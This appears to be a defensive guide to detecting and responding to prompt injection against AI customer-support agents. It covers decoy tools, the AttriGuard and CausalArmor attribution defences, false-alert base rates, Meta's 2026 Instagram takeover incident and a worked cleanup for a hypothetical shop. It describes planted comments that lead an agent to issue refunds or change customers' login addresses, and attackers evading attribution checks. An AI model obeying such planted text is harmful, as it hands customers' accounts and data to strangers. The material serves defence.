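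An attack on one customer can miss decoys even if the attacker doesn't know they exist. For example, the stranger's comment leads the agent only to Ruth's account.

Developers can also add decoy tools that no legitimate task needs. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore treats any call to one as a confirmed injection "with one hundred percent precision". This precision is an assumption, because the paper leaves the benchmark test of this detector to later work. A model could also call a decoy tool by mistake.

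In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested decoys in the laboratory, on AgentDojo. They gave agents fake tools with openly malicious names, planted fake credentials, and checked arguments against lists of approved values. On GPT-4o-mini, the system raised no alarms in 485 runs without attacks and detected 117 of the 129 attacks that the model obeyed. Planted text that warned the agents about a trap didn't reliably keep them away, and they still called fake tools 87 times.

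Much of that success came from the approved lists. On GPT-4o-mini, the lists raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. The fake credentials raised none in the standard tests because the agents never opened the files containing them. Rassul and Rashid also report detecting all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but their paper records no successful attacks in 512 undefended runs on the same model, so it is unclear what the 100% detection rate measures.

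### Testing what caused a call

The signals above depend on what a call looks like. Two systems from early 2026 instead test whether the agent would still make the call if the untrusted text had less influence or were removed. Both systems can block calls, and the same tests can also raise alerts.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, rewrite the untrusted text and run the agent again:

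1. The agent reads the original text and proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites everything that came from outside. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and direct instructions into reports of what the text contains. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The same agent chooses its next step again using the rewritten text. Its earlier actions stay the same, so differences in them can't affect the result.
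4. Software compares the two proposals. If the second run includes the same tool with the same arguments, the call goes ahead.
5. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the tool is missing from the second run, or the judge rejects the call, the software blocks it and returns a warning to the agent.

This could catch the descaling refund, which passed the shop's basic rules. After the rewriting, the planted comment would read only as a report that somebody describes such a refund policy. The agent would probably answer Ruth's question without proposing a refund, so AttriGuard would block the original call.

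Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove pieces of text instead of rewriting them. Their system runs only when the agent proposes a call that could cause harm, such as sending a message or changing a record. A small model estimates how likely the call is with all the text present, then repeats the estimate with one piece missing. The influence of a piece of text *X* on a call *Y* is

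Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* given all the text) − log P(*Y* given all the text except *X*).

The software divides each result by the length of the call, then flags an untrusted passage *S* if

Δ(*S*) > Δ(user's request) − τ.

The margin τ is normally zero, so the software flags any passage with more influence than the user's request. Raising τ flags more passages.

Suppose the address change has a probability of 0.6 with all the text present. The probability falls only to 0.55 without Ruth's request, but to 0.001 without the stranger's comment. In natural logarithms, and before dividing by length, the request's influence is about 0.09 and the comment's is about 6.4, so the software flags the comment.

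Another model then removes instructions from the flagged passage and keeps the facts. The software also hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the passage, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's claims. The agent then proposes its next step again. When the reasoning was left visible, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

#### Results and running cost

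Both systems stopped nearly all the standard attacks in laboratory tests. Each pair of figures below shows the result without the defence, then with it.

| System and test | Model | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9%, 0% | 57.6%, 67.4% | 2.8 times |
| AttriGuard, AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 0% | 59.8%, 54.4% | 2.9 times |
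| CausalArmor, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.3 times |
| CausalArmor, AgentDojo | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.2 times |
| CausalArmor, simulated shop | Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9%, 3.7% | 73.6%, 71.0% | 1.4 times |

The running times aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues measured theirs during attacks and Kim and colleagues measured theirs without any. AttriGuard should still be slower than CausalArmor, since it runs the full agent again whenever the agent proposes a call. AttriGuard also roughly doubled the amount of text that Llama processed. CausalArmor uses a small model for its test and calls the cleaning model, which needs more computation, only after flagging something.

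The simulated shop is the closest of these tests to a support desk. The attacker could read the conversation and rewrite entries in the product catalogue, which explains the attack's very high success rate when there was no defence.

He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that knew exactly how the defence worked and could revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama. PromptArmor, the strongest of the other defences on Gemini in this test, let through 29.5%. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website, which could look like a sensible step in the user's task. The agent may still take an injected action after the rewriting if the action looks like part of that task.

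Kim and colleagues derive a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task with *T* steps and *m* possible harmful actions:

P(success) ≤ *T* × *m* × e^−(β + γ).

Here β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the untrusted text is removed, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours the right action over a harmful one. With ten steps, three harmful actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is about 1%. The result requires both quantities to be positive, so it assumes that the cleaning works. This assumption fails if an attacker finds text that survives the cleaning.

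Removing one passage at a time can also miss an instruction that appears in two comments, because removing either comment leaves the other in place and neither may appear to have much influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several passages and suggest testing groups of them. They found the method robust to attacks spread over several steps, because one passage usually still triggered the harmful call.

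#### When the ticket is the request

Both methods depend on identifying which text is the user's request. This could stop Ruth's legitimate refund, because her message arrives as a tool result. Training models to rank instructions carries the same risk. He et al. exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully decide what happens, such as completing a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. An instruction to "handle ticket 7715" is close to such a task.

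As with SARA, the shop could treat only a verified customer's own message as the request. That would work for the planted comment, but it would not test instructions in the customer's message, so the shop would still need its policy check.

CausalArmor could also flag a legitimate refund. Without the order record, the model wouldn't have the number 48213 to put in the call, so the record might seem to influence the call more than Ruth's request does. This would usually delay the refund rather than prevent it, because the cleaning model should keep the order number and let the agent try again. But if the shop sent every flag to an employee, such cases could produce many false alerts.

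### Five attacks in 50,000 tickets

Suppose a large support desk receives 50,000 tickets a day, of which five contain attacks. It has a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets. On an average day, it produces:

- 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 true alerts
- 49,995 × 0.01 = 499.95 false alerts

Employees therefore see about 500 false alerts and 5 true ones a day, so only about 1% of alerts are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 42 hours a day. This many false alerts would also tire reviewers, as routine approvals do.

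Attacks are so rare that a slightly better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every attack, its 1% false alarm rate would still produce 500 false alerts. For half the alerts to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Tests of detectors show the same effect. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that 89% of one detector's alerts were real when a tenth of the texts contained attacks. At one attack in 1,000 texts, the figure fell to 7%. At one in 10,000, the rate in this example, it would be below 1%.

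An overall false alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for some detectors. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a rate of 5.7% on harmless retrieved text, which would mean about 2,850 false alerts a day if the agent retrieved one text per ticket. Most of those errors involved honest text that resembled instructions, and support tickets often contain requests to change or cancel something. Rassul and Rashid found no false alarms in 485 runs, but that result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.79%, or 395 false alerts a day.

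The more checks a ticket goes through, the more likely it is to trigger a false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at a 1% false alarm rate because a company that screens every tool result sees far more clean results than injected ones. Ruth's refund takes four tool calls. If each result had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 3.9% of such tickets would produce at least one, or about 1,970 a day.

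The support desk can greatly reduce the false alerts by running the detector only on high-impact calls, such as large refunds, changes to login addresses and emails to people who are not on the ticket. Suppose 2,000 tickets a day lead to such a call:

| What the desk checks | False alerts | Attacks caught | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 tickets | 500 | 5 of 5 | 1% |
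| 2,000 tickets, including all 5 attacks | 20 | 5 of 5 | 20% |
| 2,000 tickets, including 3 of the attacks | 20 | 3 of 5 | 13% |

In the second row, employees have 25 alerts to check, which takes about two hours. In the third row, the detector checks fewer tickets, so two attacks never reach it. These attacks might copy private data into an ordinary reply, which the desk hadn't classed as high-impact. The desk could catch or block some of them with decoy records and automatic limits on what each reply may contain, neither of which needs an employee to read every ticket.

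Requiring two signals before alerting an employee would cut the number further. If two detectors each had a 1% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, only 0.01% of legitimate tickets would trigger both, or about five of the 50,000 a day. But their errors will often coincide. A customer who has moved house, changed email address and wants a refund sent to a new card may trigger several signals at once, and a thief would pretend to be this kind of customer.

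## Stopping an incident and repairing the damage

When an alert turns out to be real, the company has to stop further calls, undo what it can and tell the people affected. Meta had to do this in 2026, after criminals used an AI support tool to take over Instagram accounts. Its letters to state officials describe the response step by step.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could reset users' passwords. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta said the assistant could "resolve account issues from start to finish".

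Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a bug in how people locked out of Instagram could reset their passwords. They could ask a tool called High Touch Support to email them a reset link, but the bug kept the system from checking that the address they gave was the one on the account. A stranger could name somebody else's account, give a new address and receive the link.

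The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. The number of stolen accounts is probably lower, because some of those logins may have come from the real owners.

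An intruder could read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed. Some intruders wanted the usernames, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hackers claimed to have taken short ones with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

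Early news reports described Meta's AI chatbot complying with hackers' requests. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported hackers' claims that they had asked the chatbot to link a new email address to the target's account. In a video that Krebs describes, the chatbot then sent that address a one-time code, which allowed a password reset. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* called this a prompt injection.

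In its letter, Meta instead states that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blames a bug in a separate code path. Meta has an obvious interest in that description, and "properly" is too generous for a tool that helped strangers get into other people's accounts. But the letter and the video are largely compatible. The assistant passed on an address that a stranger had supplied, without any need for clever persuasion, and the code behind it accepted the address without checking who owned the account.

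The evidence therefore points to a missing authorisation check, one of the four causes of a suspicious call described earlier. It does not show that content was injected, because the attackers talked to the assistant directly and nobody is known to have planted text for it to find. The Decoder also repeats the label "confused deputy", which fits better, since the assistant could start a password reset that the person asking had no right to request.

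As with other missing checks, the fix belongs in the code behind the assistant. If that code had compared the two email addresses, it would have stopped the resets no matter how the assistant behaved.

### Conflicting reports about the fix

Meta told Nebraska that an intruder could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication. According to Krebs, the hackers who released the video agreed, and they had little reason to understate what their method could do. But The Decoder reported that the attack bypassed two-factor authentication. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that security researcher Jane Manchun Wong said she had lost a secondary account with two-factor authentication enabled.

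Some of this disagreement may come from confusing two codes. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let hackers complete two-factor authentication. But the emailed code in the video was part of the password reset and may not have been the account's second factor. Wong's case is harder to explain unless the thief used another method. Meta's total doesn't resolve the disagreement because it counted only accounts without two-factor authentication.

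Reports also differ on when the attacks stopped. Meta wrote in its letter that it disabled the tool and removed the faulty path on the day it identified the attacks. A spokesman said on Monday 1 June that the problem was fixed, but The Next Web reports that more users lost access to their accounts the next day. Members of one Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that the API behind it was still reachable. Members of other channels said the method no longer worked, according to a 404 Media passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

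Some owners may have discovered an earlier theft late, and others may have mistaken Meta's security notices for an attack. The Decoder also mentions a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, that reportedly still worked. None of this shows that the first fix failed. A company can avoid the fault that the Telegram users alleged by blocking the call on its server, because anyone who knows an API's address can call it without using the button.

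### From Meta's steps to an injected call

Meta's response is still useful for an injection, because an agent that changes a login address after reading a planted comment does the same damage as one that sends a reset link to a stranger. Suppose the comment on the kettle shop's returns page stayed up for two days. The agent read it while handling 180 tickets and changed 12 customers' login addresses before an employee noticed that all 12 accounts now used returns@example.net.

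| Task | What Meta did | What the kettle shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further calls | Disabled the tool and removed the faulty code path | Make the account system refuse address changes from the agent |
| Cut off access | Required authentication before anyone could use an affected account | Replace the agent's credential and log everyone out of the 12 accounts |
| Cancel pending effects | Invalidated the reset links the faulty path had created | Cancel reset links, queued emails and unpaid refunds |
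| Remove the cause | Fixed the address check | Remove the comment and every copy, and add the missing policy check |
| Find those affected | Counted suspicious resets made through the tool | Find every ticket that read the comment or a copy |
| Reverse the changes | Had users reset their passwords through verified channels | Restore the old addresses, then reset the passwords |
| Notify | Wrote to state officials and users | Write to customers at their old addresses, and to regulators where the law requires it |

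Some official advice appears to conflict on what to do first. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises stopping ongoing harm first, using reversible measures. The shop can follow both because blocking a tool destroys no evidence. It should block the tool immediately, then copy the comment, the index and the agent's memory before deleting anything.

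The comment may contain instructions for more than one tool, so blocking only address changes could still allow unauthorised refunds. The Isle of Man centre suggests switching an abused agent to read-only tools. The kettle shop would also have to turn off `send_email`, which could still leak customers' data. Employees could answer tickets until the shop has traced the attack.

Replacing the service account's credential stops any forgotten copy of the agent, or a scheduled job, from using the old one. It doesn't remove a thief who has already logged in as Ruth, and changing her password may not either, because some websites leave existing sessions open. The shop therefore has to end those sessions itself. Connected accounts may also be affected. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) warned Instagram users that an intruder might have entered their connected Facebook or Threads accounts.

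Switching off the agent also doesn't cancel work it has already passed to other systems. An email may be waiting in the mail queue, a refund may be in the evening's payment batch, and an employee may be about to approve an action the agent proposed an hour ago. Meta invalidated every outstanding reset link from the faulty path, including any that real owners had requested. Those owners would have had to request new links, but this was a minor inconvenience compared with having to work out which links were safe.

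#### Finding every ticket that read the text

The shop should search its logs for the comment's identifier as well as the attacker's email address. A search for returns@example.net would find the 12 address changes but miss any refund or email the comment also caused. Searching for the identifier in the log field that lists the text read before each call would find all 180 tickets.

The agent may also have copied the false rule into something it wrote. To trace these copies, the shop can:

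1. List the tickets that read the comment.
2. List everything the agent saved or sent while handling them, such as customer notes, summaries and memory entries.
3. Check which of those items repeat the false rule, and find the later tickets that read them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the later tickets until no new copies appear.

Suppose the agent had written the rule into three customer notes, then read those notes while handling nine other tickets, without making more copies. The shop would then have 189 tickets to check. Searching for the comment's exact wording could miss the notes, because a model usually paraphrases when it summarises. Without a record of what the agent read, the shop would have to check every ticket from the two days the comment was up, and any later ticket where the agent might have read a copy.

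#### Restoring records in the right order

The shop needs to restore each old address before it sends a password reset or a warning, or the message will go to the attacker. It should also check that the account still has the attacker's address before overwriting it, since the customer may have already corrected it. Restoring the whole customer database from a backup would fix the 12 accounts but erase two days of genuine changes.

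Before turning the tool back on, the shop should test the repair. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, then restoring service in stages with closer monitoring. The kettle shop could put the comment back on a test copy of its website and run refund tickets against it. If the model still proposes an address change, the new policy check should refuse it. The shop should also send the forbidden call directly, because the model may ignore the comment during a test and leave the check untested.

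### Why restarting the agent is not enough

Restarting an agent clears its current input but doesn't remove the planted comment, which is stored elsewhere. The next refund request puts the comment back into the agent's input without the attacker doing anything.

Adding a warning to the agent's instructions has a similar weakness, because it doesn't remove the injected comment. The warning may make the attack succeed less often, but the attack could still succeed on any refund request. The warning is a reasonable emergency measure while employees look for the comment.

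Deleting the comment from the website may not remove it from the agent's index. Many search systems store passages separately, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers the software uses to find passages with similar meanings. The agent can still retrieve the old passage until the index is rebuilt. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarantining the source, removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings. The Isle of Man centre also advises making sure that the agent can't retrieve the malicious source again.

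Memory has to be cleaned separately because developers design it to survive a restart. If the agent has saved the false rule as a fact about how the shop handles refunds, it may apply the rule even to tickets for which it never retrieves the returns page. The coalition's sample procedure for a poisoned memory is to suspend access to the affected part, have analysts compare it with earlier harmless entries, and then delete or relabel the malicious ones. Clearing all memory is quicker, but it removes useful notes and can destroy evidence if nobody has made a copy.

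If the shop later restores last week's help index from a backup after an unrelated crash, the comment returns with it. The shop should keep the comment's identifier on a blocklist that the indexing program checks every time it runs. It also has to close the route the comment came in by, since the stranger can post a new one with different wording.

### Which actions the shop can undo

Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise companies to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. For the kettle shop, it is useful to distinguish reversible actions, which it can cancel or restore, from compensable ones, where it can make up for the harm but not erase it. The same tool call can move from one class to another as time passes:

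| Tool | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Before the payment system sends the money | After payment, if the customer repays it or the shop absorbs the loss | Not usually |
| `change_account_email` | Before anyone logs in through the new address | After a thief places orders, if the shop cancels or refunds them | After a thief has read the account |
| `send_email` | While the message is still in the queue | After a false offer goes out, if the shop corrects or honours it | After another customer's data goes out |
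| `look_up_orders` and `read_ticket` | Nothing to undo while the data stays inside the shop | Not applicable | After the data leaves through another tool |

A company can therefore make some actions safer by delaying them. If the shop held each outgoing email for ten minutes, an alert during that time could still stop it. The shop could also send a warning to the old address and wait a day before changing a login address, which would give Ruth a chance to object before the stranger gained access.

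These delays also affect honest customers. Few people would notice an email arriving ten minutes late, but a day is a long wait for someone locked out of an account, and Instagram's AI assistant was supposed to spare people such slow recoveries. The longer delay is easiest to justify for changes that give a new address control of an account, because a mistake can expose private messages or orders, and nobody can undo that.

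### Putting a limit on the loss

The shop can also limit the damage before it knows that an attack is happening. Suppose code outside the model caps each of an agent's refunds at $50 and allows 20 refunds an hour, and employees detect an attack and stop refunds within six hours. The largest possible loss is:

$50 × 20 refunds an hour × 6 hours = $6,000.

The code issues at most 120 refunds in that time, however often the model follows planted instructions. Honest customers' refunds also count towards the 120, so the actual loss would normally be smaller.

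The hourly limit has to cover the whole service account. If each ticket had its own allowance of 20 refunds, a comment that affected 100 tickets could cause 2,000 refunds. A rolling limit, which counts the refunds in the previous 60 minutes, would cap the loss from an attack between 9:30 and 15:30 at $6,000. A counter that resets on the hour would allow a loss of $7,000, because the attack falls in seven clock hours.

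Six hours is also an assumption, and the shop may take longer. If an attack lasted 44 days, as the one on Instagram did by Maine's dates, the same limits would allow a loss of $1,056,000. A separate cap of $2,000 a day would reduce this to $88,000, but could delay legitimate refunds if a batch of kettles were faulty. An attacker could also deliberately use up the daily allowance so that real customers got no refunds. The shop should send refunds above the cap to an employee instead of refusing them.

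The important measure is the time until the calls stop, which may be well after the first alert. An employee who sees the alert at night has to know how to disable the tool and have permission to do it. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and gives the technical work to an engineer. The Coalition also recommends that contracts specify what each outside supplier must do, which is important for a shop that rents its agent and can't clear the supplier's stored copies itself.

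Practice can shorten the delay. The six agencies recommend testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise, and the coalition suggests quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an attack. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the kettle shop could suspend address changes once three accounts receive the same new address, which would have prevented at least nine of the 12 changes even with no one awake.

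A limit on money restricts losses from refunds but not the theft of data. If the shop allowed five address changes an hour, a six-hour incident would expose at most 30 accounts. That limit helps, but each of those accounts could contain sensitive information. For irreversible actions, the shop should count the people who could be affected and decide how many it can accept.

### Notifying customers and regulators

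An injected call that exposes personal data can create a legal duty to notify people. The Coalition for Secure AI treats personal data leaked through an AI system as covered by breach laws, which include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU and separate notification laws in all 50 US states. Banks, health organisations and operators of critical infrastructure may have additional duties, and deadlines differ, so the coalition advises companies to involve lawyers.

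Unauthorised refunds that exposed nobody's data might not count as a data breach, but the 12 changed login addresses at the kettle shop probably would, at least where a stranger could have read a customer's account. The shop may be unable to prove that anyone did. Meta faced the same uncertainty and listed in its letter the categories of information that intruders could have reached.

Meta's filings also show that a company may have to report an incident in more than one state. Meta wrote to Nebraska about 37 users and reported 30 in Maine. It sent the Nebraska letter five days after discovery, and a notice to users is dated 12 June, a week after the letter. Maine's listing gives 19 June as the date of consumer notification. According to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026), some users had reportedly received password-reset messages in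 the first week of June. Those messages helped secure accounts quickly, but without a full explanation, some recipients could reasonably have mistaken them for another attack.

The kettle shop's notice to Ruth should give the dates when a stranger could have used her account and list what that person could have seen. It should also explain what the shop has already changed and what she still needs to do, such as choosing a new password. It is safest to ask her to open the shop's website herself, because a thief who had read her orders could send a convincing imitation of the notice with a link to a false login page.
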